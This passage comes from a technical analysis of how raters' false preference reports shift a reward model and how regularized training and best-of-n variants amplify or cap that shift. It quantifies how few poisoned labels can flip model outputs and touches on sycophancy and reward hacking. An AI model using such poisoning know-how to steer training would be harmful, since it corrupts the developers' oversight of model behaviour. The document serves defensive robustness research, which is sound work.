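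Coverage, a quantity used by Aminian and colleagues, tracks this change. It is the average factor by which training has raised the probability of the responses the new policy produces. For the rare response, coverage is 1.004 with β = 1 and 36 with β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, it approaches 100, which is one over the response's reference probability. Aminian and colleagues' bounds on the true reward lost when a developer selects responses with an imperfect reward model multiply the reward error by the square root of this limit, which is 10 for the rare response and 1.4 for the evenly split one.

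This result depends heavily on the absence of an honest reward gap. Suppose honest raters put A behind by 0.2. The shift of 0.5 then gives A a lead of 0.3, and its probability reaches 17% at β = 0.1 and 80% at β = 0.05. If honest raters put A behind by 0.6, the same shift doesn't reverse the ranking, and A's probability never exceeds 1% at any β. A response's low probability under the reference policy is a fixed obstacle that weak regularization overcomes, but an honest reward gap becomes a larger obstacle as β falls, and manipulation removes it only by reversing the ranking.

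### The covariance identity

Real manipulations shift many responses by different amounts, and a manipulator may value the responses differently too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact expression for such cases. Their subject is the tendency of trained models to agree with users' false beliefs, but their first theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour. In the notation used here, if g(y) measures the behaviour, training changes its average by

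Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where Z is again the average of exp(r/β), and both the average and the covariance run over responses from the base policy. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together.

This measures the total effect of training, of which a manipulator's gain is only part. With β = 0.05 and the smaller shift from the table, training lowers A from 50% to 1.8%. The theorem correctly gives a fall of 48 points, although the manipulation left A 2 points higher than honest training would have.

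The remedy is to use the honest policy as the base. The manipulated reward is the honest reward plus the shift δ(y), so its exponential weight is the honest weight times exp(δ/β). Tilting the reference by the manipulated reward is therefore the same as tilting the honest policy by the shift alone. If u(y) is the manipulator's utility,

gain = Cov_h( u, exp(δ/β) ) / E_h[ exp(δ/β) ]

where the subscript h means that responses come from the honest policy at the same β. The proof takes one line. The manipulated policy's expected utility is E_h[u exp(δ/β)] / E_h[exp(δ/β)], and subtracting E_h[u] leaves the covariance on top.

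If the shifts are small compared with β, exp(δ/β) is close to 1 + δ/β, and the identity reduces to

gain ≈ Cov_h( u, δ ) / β

To first order, then, a manipulation gains nothing if it raises the reward of responses without regard to what the manipulator wants. In the table's first row, the first-order approximation gives a gain of 7.1 points for the smaller shift, and the exact gain is 7.3. With β = 0.1, where the shift is three times β, the approximation gives 2 points when the exact gain is 11, which is too inaccurate to be useful.

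The gain depends on β through both the 1/β factor in this formula and the covariance, which varies with β through the honest policy. For a very small shift and an even reference, the gain is largest when β is about 0.65 times the honest gap, and it falls off on both sides. The belief that weak regularization always amplifies manipulation probably comes from the 1/β factor.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a lemma that locates the turning point in general. As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity under the tilted policy changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under that policy. The gain is a difference between two such averages, so its rate of change is

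Cov_m( u, r + δ ) − Cov_h( u, r )

where m marks the manipulated policy and r is the honest reward. The gain can turn only where the two covariances are equal. For the smaller shift, both are −0.041 at β ≈ 0.215.

There may be more than one such point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the related question of how expected true reward changes as a developer optimizes an imperfect proxy harder. It states that for any bounded true reward, the curve is either monotone or has exactly one turning point. This is true only under some restriction on how true reward varies with the proxy. Suppose proxy rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the only truly good responses are the top 0.1% by proxy reward and those between the top 1% and the top 10%. The tilted policy then produces a good response 14% of the time with β =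 1, 72% with β = 1/30, 31% with β = 1/300 and 95% with β = 1/3000. If a manipulator's favoured responses were distributed across the rewards in the same way, the probability of producing one would rise, fall and rise again as β decreased.

### Why disagreement makes a prompt movable

If the manipulator only cares whether the response belongs to some set S, the identity becomes

gain = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / [ p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀ ]

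where p is the honest probability of S, M₁ is the average of exp(δ/β) inside S, and M₀ is the average outside it. This is the second corollary of Shapira and colleagues, with the honest policy again in place of the base.

The factor p(1 − p), which also appears in the rule for very small shifts, measures how evenly the honest policy splits its probability between the two kinds of response. A manipulation works by moving probability from one kind to the other, so it has no effect if the policy produces only one kind.

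The formula also explains the table. As β falls, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−0.5/β). For the smaller shift, the multiplier M₁ grows only as exp(0.3/β), so their product goes to zero. For the larger shift, M₁ grows as exp(0.6/β), so the product grows and the gain rises until the denominator caps it at 100 points.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge, with p(1 − p) near zero, effectively eliminates the amplification of sycophancy. For manipulation, the effect of confidence depends on its source and on β. The rare response above had p(1 − p) = 0.0099 and still gained 59 percentage points at β = 0.1, because the manipulation multiplied its odds by 148. Confidence protects a prompt if the reward shift is small relative to β, or if the confidence rests on an honest reward gap that the manipulation doesn't reverse.

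The same factor appears in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies training models to solve problems with rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right. If a model always or never solves a problem, its starting policy is already optimal for that problem, so training has nothing to change. Problems that it solves about half the time give the strongest learning signal.

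Training starts from the reference policy, so the variation in reward across that policy's responses affects how quickly a manipulation changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the rewards vary little across the starting policy's responses, the training gradient is close to zero and the parameters stay near their initial values. In the rare-response example, the manipulated rewards have a variance of 0.0025 under the reference, about 1/25 of the variance the same shift produces on an evenly split prompt. A short training run could therefore stop well before A reaches 60%.

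### When a few high rewards reverse the effect

When regularization is weak, a few extreme rewards can outweigh the average, which can change both the direction and the size of the effect.

Shapira and colleagues construct an example for sycophancy. Every agreeing response has a reward of 1. A small fraction η of the correcting responses have a reward of R, which is greater than 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. If ηR is below 1, agreement has the higher average reward, so light optimization makes the model more sycophantic. Strong enough optimization makes it less sycophantic by favoring the few corrections with reward R.

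A manipulation can backfire in the same way. Suppose the honest rewards are all equal, and the model favours the tram half the time. False reports raise every pro-tram response by 0.3. But the reward model generalizes imperfectly and also raises 1% of the anti-tram responses by 1.0, perhaps because they share a confident style with the responses the rater marked as winners. The average shift is 0.3 on one side and 0.01 on the other, so the first-order formula predicts a gain at every β. The exact probability of a pro-tram response is

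- 57% with β = 1,
- 64% with β = 0.2,
- 46% with β = 0.15,
- 8% with β = 0.1.

At the last setting, the manipulator loses 42 points, and the model almost always generates arguments against the tram in the style she accidentally promoted. She could just as well have gained if the few extreme shifts had been in her favour.

How often this happens depends on the tails of the reward distributions, and there is little evidence about them. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores that one reward model gave to 128 responses on each of three random prompts, and the distributions were skewed to different degrees. The side with the higher average therefore may not have the higher extremes.

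### Averaging over many prompts

A manipulator may care about a class of questions, such as every question about public transport. The honest gap varies across these questions, which changes how the total gain depends on β.

Suppose the gaps are spread evenly from 1 against the manipulator's side to 1 in its favour, the reference is evenly split on each prompt, and false reports shift every prompt by 0.3. The average gain is 6.9 points with β = 1, 14.7 with β = 0.2 and 15.0 with β = 0.1, and it stays at 15 for smaller β. In the limit, the manipulator gains 100 points on the 15% of prompts where the honest gap against it is smaller than 0.3, and nothing on the rest.

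The hump in the table therefore disappears when the gain is averaged over prompts. As β falls, the policy splits its probability between responses on fewer prompts, but the manipulation moves it further on those prompts, and the two effects cancel. The gain still becomes concentrated on fewer prompts. With β = 1, the manipulation shifts the policy by 5 to 8 points on every prompt. With a very small β, the policy hardly moves on 85% of prompts, and on the remaining 15%, where honest opinion was most evenly divided, it switches completely from one response to the other.

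## Theory: how best-of-n selection responds to a shifted reward

A manipulated reward model can change what users read even if the developer never trains the language model on it. With best-of-n, the system samples n responses from the unchanged reference policy and shows the user the one that scores highest. A reward shift changes the output only if it moves the favoured response past the other candidates.

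### The best-of-n distribution

Let U(y) be the reward quantile of a response y: the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y. Assume for now that draws never tie. For the system to return y, one of the draws must be y, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so

π_n(y) = n × π_ref(y) × U(y)^(n−1)

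With n = 16, a response at the very top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely as under the reference policy. A response at the 83rd percentile is equally likely under both, and one at the median becomes about two thousand times less likely.

Drawing the same response twice also counts as a tie, so this formula is exact only in the limit where every response is rare. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when different responses have different rewards, the exact probability is U(y)^n − U⁻(y)^n, where U⁻(y) is the probability that a draw scores strictly lower than y. For long answers, which a model almost never writes twice, the two formulas nearly agree.

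These formulas depend on the reward only through U, so only rank matters. Doubling every reward or dividing by the standard deviation has no effect on best-of-n selection, although the same rescaling can change a trained policy a great deal. A unanimous vote that pushes a response's reward towards infinity helps that response no more than a vote that just ranks it first.

Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This holds with or without ties, because best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a response y at least once in n tries is at most n × π_ref(y). If a set of responses has total reference probability p, the probability that best-of-n returns a response from the set is between p^n and 1 − (1 − p)^n for any reward model. The lower limit is the chance that all n draws come from the set,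 and the upper limit is the chance that at least one does.

Best-of-n selection can multiply a response's probability by at most n, but regularized training has no such cap. At β = 0.1, a reward shift of 0.5 raised a response's probability from 1% under the reference policy to 60%. Best-of-16 can return that response at most 15% of the time, however large the shift. Under best-of-64, the probability of a one-in-a-million response stays below 64 in a million.

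*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is itself a tilted policy, for a different reward. If the reward is the logarithm of the quantile (plus a small correction for ties), the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/(n − 1) is exactly the best-of-n distribution. The β = 1/15 of best-of-16 can't be compared directly with the β = 0.1 of a trained policy to judge which is regularized more weakly, because the KL penalty is weighed against a different reward in each case.

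Sessa and colleagues use this result to train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that users get a similar answer from a single draw. They train in rounds, because best-of-2 applied to the output of best-of-2 is best-of-4. Ten rounds of perfect imitation would give best-of-1024, raising the cap on how much a response's probability can grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1,024. They conjecture that depending only on rank makes the method more robust to flaws in the reward model. This dependence prevents a manipulator from gaining anything by exaggerating a response's lead, but it also gives even the smallest lead full effect.

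### When a tiny lead decides the outcome

Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers about the tram line name a particular builder. Honest raters find these answers slightly worse, so their reward is −0.01, while every other answer has a reward of 0. A manipulator raises the reward of these answers to 0.01. On an isolated pair, this shift of 0.02 requires changing the vote by half a percentage point.

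Before the manipulation, the system names the builder only if all n draws do. With n = 4 that happens about six times in a million. Afterwards it names the builder whenever at least one draw does, with probability 1 − 0.95^n:

- 19% with n = 4,
- 56% with n = 16,
- 96% with n = 64.

A policy trained with β = 0.1 on the same rewards would go from 4.5% to 5.5%. For a trained policy, a shift of Δ can raise any event's probability by at most tanh(Δ/4β), which falls to zero as Δ does. Best-of-n has no equivalent bound. When rewards are this close together, any shift that reverses their ranking produces the full effect.

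Best-of-n selection is even more sensitive in the original tram example. Honest raters found A and B equally good, so best-of-n with random tie-breaking returns A 20% of the time, as the reference does. One false report in a hundred changes the vote to 51–49 in A's favor, and best-of-4 then returns A 59% of the time. The other nine false reports don't raise this rate any further. Under training with β = 0.1, one false report would raise A to 27%, and all ten would raise it to 94%.

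In this respect best-of-n resembles training with β close to zero, where the outcome also depends on which response ranks first. But best-of-n can't return the top-ranked response more often than it draws it, which also limits the effect of accidental reward increases. In the earlier example of a manipulation that backfired, false reports raised the reward of all pro-tram responses by 0.3 but also raised the reward of 1% of the anti-tram responses by 1.0. Training with β = 0.1 then produced pro-tram responses only 8% of the time. The accidental winners make up 0.5% of the reference policy's output, so best-of-n seldom draws one when n is small. It returns a pro-tram response 92% of the time with n = 4 or 16, and 73% with n = 64. The manipulation backfires only when n is at least 139.

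Shapira and colleagues have a general formula for such cases. Best-of-n changes the average of any measure of behaviour g by n times the covariance, under the reference policy, between g and U^(n−1). Applying this to the honest and the manipulated reward models and subtracting gives the manipulator's gain:

gain = n × Cov( u, U_m^(n−1) − U_h^(n−1) )

where u is the manipulator's utility and U_m and U_h are the manipulated and honest quantiles. For a trained policy the honest reward drops out once the honest policy serves as the base, but quantiles don't add up as rewards do. The effect of a shift under best-of-n therefore depends on what it overtakes.

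### When rewards are spread out

Two fixed texts, such as "Yes" and "No", produce the sharp case whenever the reward model scores them differently. Longer answers usually don't, because a reward model gives different scores to different wordings of the same position. Suppose the rewards of pro-tram and anti-tram responses initially follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. A manipulation then raises the reward of every pro-tram response by a small amount Δ.

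Let T be the winning candidate's score, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The odds that a response with that score is pro-tram are the reference odds times the ratio of the two bell curves at T. For a small shift, that ratio is about exp(T × Δ/σ). The winner's log-odds therefore rise by about T × Δ/σ, and averaging over possible winners gives

gain ≈ p(1 − p) × m_n × Δ/σ

where p is the reference probability of a pro-tram response and m_n is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 4, 16 and 64, m_n is 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34. A trained policy gains p(1 − p)Δ/β from the same small shift, so best-of-n responds like a policy trained with β = σ/m_n.

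The number m_n never exceeds √(2 log n) and grows at about that rate for large n, so the equivalent 1/β increases very slowly. With a reward spread of 1, going from 4 candidates to 64 lowers the equivalent β only from 0.97 to 0.43. Matching β = 0.1 would take more than e^50 (about 5 × 10²¹) candidates.

The next table shows how many percentage points a shift of 0.1 gains when the reference policy is evenly split.

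| Reward spread | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Trained, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 21 | 27 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 36 | 42 | 23 |

The trained policy gains 23 points in every row because the log-odds rule contains Δ and β but not the spread. Best-of-n amplifies a small shift less than the trained policy does when the reward spread exceeds β × m_n. For β = 0.1, the spread must exceed 0.10 with n = 4, 0.18 with n = 16 and 0.23 with n = 64. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a spread of about 1 and used β = 0.1 or less, so best-of-n would be a much safer choice on such a system.

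That comparison assumes the trained policy reaches its exact optimum, which favors β = 0.1. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average reward at the optimum is ten standard deviations above the reference. Real reward distributions are unlikely to stay normal that far out, and a real training run would probably stop long before it got there.

A fairer comparison holds the average reward fixed. With normal rewards, a trained policy raises the average by σ²/β and best-of-n raises it by σ × m_n. These are equal when β = σ/m_n, which is also when the two methods respond equally to a small shift. So in this case a developer who wants a given improvement in average reward can't reduce the sensitivity to small manipulations by choosing one method over the other. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if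 the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the improvement grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. For best-of-n, that divergence is below log n, so the limit again has the form √(log n).

An honest reward gap affects best-of-n selection differently from training. In training, with a gap of 0.5 against the manipulator, the manipulator gained less and less from a shift of 0.3 once β fell below about 0.2. In best-of-n, with the same gap and shift and a reward spread of 1, the gain is 7 points at n = 4, 12 at n = 16 and 15 at n = 64, and it would peak somewhere around a hundred thousand draws. At any practical n, then, more candidates help the manipulator even when the shift doesn't reverse the average ranking.

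### Distance from the reference policy

If every response is rare and no rewards tie, the winner's quantile u has density n u^(n−1), whereas a single draw's quantile is uniform. The KL divergence of the first from the second is

log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Best-of-n would need about 8,100 draws to reach the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues once set as a training target.

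Many papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

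The reason is easiest to see on a line from 0 to 1. Arrange the responses along it in order of reward, each occupying a segment as long as its reference probability. Drawing n uniform points and taking the response under the highest one is the same as best-of-n. The position of the highest point has exactly the divergence in the formula. But the user sees only which segment the point fell in, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. (Mroueh's proof relies on this principle, known as the data processing inequality.)

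Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-n formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the largest probability of any single response. With n = 16 and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The error is large for prompts with a few dominant answers. When they tested an instruction-tuned Gemma model on questions such as the capital of France, the formula was already a loose upper bound at n ≈ 20.

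The formula for the distance from the reference depends only on n, so that distance can't be used to detect manipulation. Best-of-n moves equally far from the reference whether the reward model is manipulated, unmanipulated, or gives each response a fixed score chosen at random. The win rate is no more informative, since rearranging the ranking wouldn't change it either. Beirami and colleagues show that the reward model scores the returned response above a single reference draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and almost exactly that often when individual responses are rare enough.

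### How close best-of-n comes to the tilted policy

When the reward is normally distributed, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, and a trained policy with the same average reward has 1.56. Two papers prove that this modest difference becomes negligible, relative to length, for long responses. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. It sets n to the exponential of the KL budget, so a budget of 8 nats corresponds to about 3,000 draws. As the response grows longer, best-of-n and the tilted policy with that budget earn asymptotically equal rewards, which implies that the divergence between the two policies per token goes to zero. The total divergence over a long response could still be appreciable. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*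 (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on the ones just before it.

A sum over many tokens tends towards a normal distribution, so these theorems mostly describe the smooth case and provide no guarantee for prompts where rewards are bunched. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, a 2025 paper discussed below, gives an example with three possible outputs in which best-of-n falls visibly short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence until n is about 50.

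Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two policies coincide exactly at finite n. Assuming no ties, this happens only if the rewards have a hard maximum and thin out exponentially below it. In the notation used here, the matching coefficient is then

β = σ/(n − 1)

For normal rewards, the equivalent β is σ/m_n. With a spread of 1 and n = 16, this is 0.57, compared with 0.067 if the rewards are exponential with a ceiling. Best-of-16 would therefore amplify a small shift less than training at β = 0.1 in the normal case and more in the exponential case. The √(2 log n) rule depends on good responses becoming steadily rarer as the reward rises. If a reward model gives many good responses nearly the same high score, a small shift moves the favoured ones past many others.

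### Soft and randomized selection

The sharp case arises because best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring candidate, however narrow the lead. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces that rule with random selection among the n candidates, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r/β). (The paper writes the temperature β as λ.) A very small β recovers ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one recovers the reference policy. For any fixed β, the result approaches the tilted policy as n grows.

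Soft best-of-n restores the guarantee that best-of-n lacks. Its choice among the drawn candidates is a tilted policy over those candidates, so the limit of tanh(Δ/4β) applies to each set of candidates and to the average over sets. A response's probability also still can't exceed n times its reference probability, because the system can only pick what it has drawn. In the tram builder example, soft best-of-n with β = 0.1 would mention the builder about 5% of the time both before and after the manipulation. For the 1% response that training raised to 60%, soft best-of-16 with the same β and shift gives 14%.

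The second cap weakens as n increases. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the KL divergence between the tilted policy and soft best-of-n by sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With β = 1, the bound is 0.017 nats at sixteen draws. With β = 0.1, getting it below 0.01 nats takes about 550,000 draws. At a low temperature and an ordinary n, soft best-of-n may therefore still differ substantially from the trained policy, which is an advantage against manipulation of rare responses. Aminian and colleagues find that the smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor, both in their bounds and in their experiments.

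Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which keeps the highest-score rule but randomizes the number of candidates. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many draws. Averaging n u^(n−1) over the random n gives a density of

(μu + 1) exp( μ(u − 1) )

The exponential makes this very similar to a tilted policy whose reward is the quantile u. When the two policies were matched on average reward, their divergences from the reference differed by at most 0.007 nats.

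That near-match assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed. A developer can always transform them to be so, as the paper argues, but the transformation replaces each reward with its rank. Best-of-Poisson therefore favors a response with a narrow lead as strongly as one with a wide lead. With an average of 16 draws, it would name the tram builder 55% of the time after the manipulation, compared with 56% for ordinary best-of-16.

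### Large n and pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n under an imperfect reward model, where regret is the shortfall in expected true reward compared with a good policy. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between learned and true reward on the reference policy's responses. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are likelier to include a good response. The other part grows as √n × ε, because more draws also include more responses that the reward model scores wrongly. They also construct cases in which the regret grows as √n × ε, up to logarithmic factors.

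Manipulation can produce such a case. Suppose false reports raise the reward of a fraction 1/n of the reference policy's responses by Δ, enough to rank them above all the others. The error ε is then Δ/√n. But best-of-n returns one of the raised responses about 63% of the time, so the average error in the responses it returns is 0.63Δ, or 0.63 × √n × ε. With n = 64, the manipulator needs to affect only 1.6% of the reference policy's responses.

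Choosing n well limits the damage, but the worst-case regret at the best n still scales as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves ε. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that this conclusion depends on measuring success by expected reward. They prove that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when success is measured by win rate against the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair of responses incorrectly, and the part of their bound due to this error grows in proportion to n.

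The two measures give very different results for the tram builder. The manipulation changes the order of 9.5% of all pairs, which is a serious error by Sriraman and Block's measure, but the root-mean-square error is almost zero, at 0.0045. Both descriptions are reasonable. At n = 64 the manipulator has taken over most of the output, but the developer loses very little true reward because honest raters were nearly indifferent.

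Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. The optimal weight on each response is then

max( 0, (r − λ)/β )

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. The algorithm approximates this policy by drawing candidates and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. For any fixed β, the regret guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so extra draws can't push performance below it.

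For a common response, the change makes little difference. With the ten false reports from the tram example and β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy answers A 85% of the time, and the ordinary tilted policy 94%. For the response with a 1% reference probability and a shift of 0.5, it gives 6% where the tilted policy gives 60%. (The same β doesn't mean quite the same strength under the two penalties, but no such adjustment would explain a gap that large in one case and that small in the other.)

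Sriraman and Block suggest a simpler method, which draws n candidates and returns a random one from the top n/M. A response's probability can then grow by a factor of at most about M, however many candidates the system draws. But the cutoff is as sharp as before. With M = 16 and many draws, the system names the tram builder 80% of the time after the manipulation and essentially never before it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider penalties on the whole distribution too conservative, because they discourage good unusual responses along with bad ones. Their method instead lowers each response's score according to how unfamiliar it is. To measure this, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then take its prediction error on the new response. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and pick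 the candidate with the highest result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the correction, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1%.

The correction protects against false reports less than those figures suggest. It penalizes responses unlike the ones the network trained on, but a manipulator can promote responses that the reference policy often writes. The network predicts the features of these responses well, so they keep nearly all of their inflated reward, and the system still returns the candidate with the highest score.

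## Theory: what regularization does to the incentive to misreport and to its cost

A rater can gain by misreporting even when she is the only rater. Suppose she values A at 1 and B at 0, and the reference policy writes each half the time. If she reports truthfully, she picks A in 73% of comparisons, the fitted reward gap is 1, and training with β = 1 produces a model that answers A 73% of the time. If she instead picks A in 88% of comparisons, the gap is 2 and the model answers A 88% of the time.

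The KL penalty creates this motive. The developer weighs her reward against distance from the reference policy, but she cares only about the answers, so she would like a smaller β than the developer chose. She can't change β, but she can double her rewards, which has the same effect on the policy as halving it. With a true gap of 1, doubling raises the probability of A

- from 55% to 60% with β = 5,
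- from 73% to 88% with β = 1,
- from 99.995% to almost exactly 100% with β = 0.1.

With β = 0.1, she has little left to gain because A already leads. With β = 5, doubling the gap doesn't gain her much either, but she can exaggerate more than that. If she picks A almost every time and the fitted gap reaches 10, the model answers A 88% of the time.

The same holds with any number of responses. If a sole rater multiplies her true rewards by a factor c, her expected utility rises at a rate of Var(u)/β per unit of c, where Var(u) is the variance of her utility u across the current policy's responses. This follows from Shapira and colleagues' lemma on how averages change with 1/β. The variance is positive as long as the model still gives some answers that she likes less than others, so exaggerating further increases her expected utility.

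Her motive to misreport disappears only if she also bears the KL penalty. The tilted policy for her true rewards maximizes expected reward minus β × KL, so if that were her utility, no lie could help her. In the example with β = 1, doubling the reported gap raises her expected reward by 0.15 but the penalty by 0.22.

Rescaling the rewards before training, as Ziegler and colleagues did, cancels the effect of a rater doubling all her rewards, but she can still gain by changing their relative sizes. Suppose she values three equally common responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the developer divides all rewards by their standard deviation. With β = 1, truthful reports give her an expected utility of 0.831, and claiming that the middle response is worthless raises it to 0.855.

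Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study several groups that each submit a reward model to a provider. The provider trains one language model to maximize the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Each group values the result only by its own expected reward. Rewards can't be negative, and each group's must have a maximum of 1 (or sum to 1), so no group can scale its rewards up. They prove that a group can always gain by lying, whatever the other groups report, if it likes some responses more than others and gives even its least favourite a positive reward. It only has to understate its reward for that response. When the least favourite has a reward of zero, they show that some profitable lie still exists under conditions that they argue nearly always hold.

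### How much one rater can gain

Differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that handle personal data, bounds the gain from misreporting. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data never changes the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of exp(ε). McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that people have little reason to lie to such an algorithm, since no one person has much effect on its output. Pai and Roth give a short proof in their survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013). If a person's utility lies between 0 and 1, a lie can multiply its expected value by at most exp(ε). For ε up to 1, that factor is at most 1 + 2ε, so no lie gains more than 2ε.

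One such algorithm is McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, which picks each outcome with probability proportional to

exp( ε q / 2L )

where q is the outcome's score and L, the sensitivity, is the most that one person's report can change any score. If the scores are rewards, this is the tilted policy for a uniform reference, with β = 2L/ε. An uneven reference doesn't weaken the guarantee. One rater's report changes each exp(r/β) by a factor of at most exp(L/β), and therefore changes their weighted sum Z by no more than that. The probability of any response then changes by a factor of at most exp(2L/β). So KL-regularized training is already differentially private towards its raters, with ε = 2L/β for each sampled answer, as long as L is finite and training reaches the optimum.

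The tanh bound on the gain from a reward shift is tighter than the bound of 2ε. If no reward changes by more than L, the largest and smallest changes differ by at most 2L, so the gain is at most tanh(L/(2β)) = tanh(ε/4). This is at most ε/4, an eighth of 2ε.

Suppose the developer averages the rewards of 100 raters, each between 0 and 1. One rater can change any average by at most 0.01, so her gain can't exceed 0.5 percentage points with β = 1, 5 points with β = 0.1, or 46 points with β = 0.01. The same limits apply if she cares about an average over many prompts, but not if she only needs A to appear at least once across a thousand conversations. Pai and Roth note that two ε-private outputs together are only 2ε-private, and the guarantee weakens further with each additional output.

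An ordinary reward model doesn't average bounded scores, and its sensitivity on a pair with unanimous labels is unlimited unless the developer regularizes the fit. The number of raters whose judgments affect a given prompt also matters. A company may employ thousands of raters, only one of whom has ever compared answers about a particular tram line.

The bound also applies to groups that collude. Pai and Roth contrast this with exactly truthful mechanisms, which generally offer no protection against collusion. If a fraction f of the raters coordinate, their gain is at most tanh(f/2β). For 5% of raters, the bound is 2.5 points with β = 1 and 24 points with β = 0.1.

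Raters can do damage together without coordinating. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 mildly prefer A, with a reward gap of 0.5, and the other 40 strongly prefer B, with a gap of 1. The average favours B by 0.1, so with β = 0.1 and a reference policy split evenly between A and B, the policy trained on honest reports answers A 27% of the time. If one of the 60 exaggerates her gap to 1, that rises by one percentage point. If all 60 do so, it rises to 88%. The other 40 can't offset this by exaggerating too, because their reports are already at the maximum. A small individual gain is therefore weak protection against manipulation if lying carries no penalty and many people have the same reason to do it.

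Pai and Roth also discuss a drawback of relying on privacy to keep people honest. If no report affects the outcome much, any report serves the person making it nearly as well as the truth, so a rater who clicks at random loses almost nothing. One remedy is to make people's own reports binding on them. In an auction of digital goods where the seller picks a single price, for example, a bidder who overstates what she would pay may have to buy for more than the good is worth to her. Hired raters face no similar penalty, since few of them will depend on the answers they help to shape.

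### What the developer gives up

Strong regularization limits each rater's influence by limiting everybody's influence, so the developer also learns less from honest raters. Pai and Roth give a bound on the resulting loss. With probability at least 1 − η, the exponential mechanism picks an outcome whose score is within β log(|R|/η) of the best, where |R| is the number of possible outcomes. For a language model, |R| is astronomically large and the bound is useless. The reference policy rescues it. If good responses make up a fraction g of what the reference policy writes, the same argument puts the tilted policy's reward within

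β log( 1 / gη )

of theirs. With g = 1% and η = 5%, this is 7.6β. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee means nothing with β = 1 and very little with β = 0.1, but with β = 0.01 the shortfall is at most 0.08.

Halving β halves this shortfall and roughly doubles the cap on a rater's gain, until the cap approaches 100 points. The trade-off is less severe with more raters. At β = 0.01, no single rater can gain more than 46 points when there are 100 raters, or more than 0.5 points when there are 10,000.

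Having many raters doesn't by itself limit each one's influence if a small change in the reports can flip the outcome, as it can when training with β close to zero. Pai and Roth describe a town where everybody prefers either the beach or the mountains but also likes company. A planner sends everyone to whichever place the majority prefers. However large the town is, one false report can redirect everyone when the count is nearly even.

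### Payments that make honesty optimal

Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, show that suitable payments completely remove the incentive to misreport. They score each outcome by the sum of everyone's reported valuations. The exponential mechanism then maximizes expected total value plus a multiple of the entropy of the outcome distribution. With a uniform reference policy, this objective equals expected total reward minus β × KL, up to a constant.

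Each participant pays the amount by which her presence reduces the objective for everyone else. With a general reference policy, her payment is

(the best value of the others' total reward − β × KL, without her) − (the others' total reward − β × KL, under the policy actually trained)

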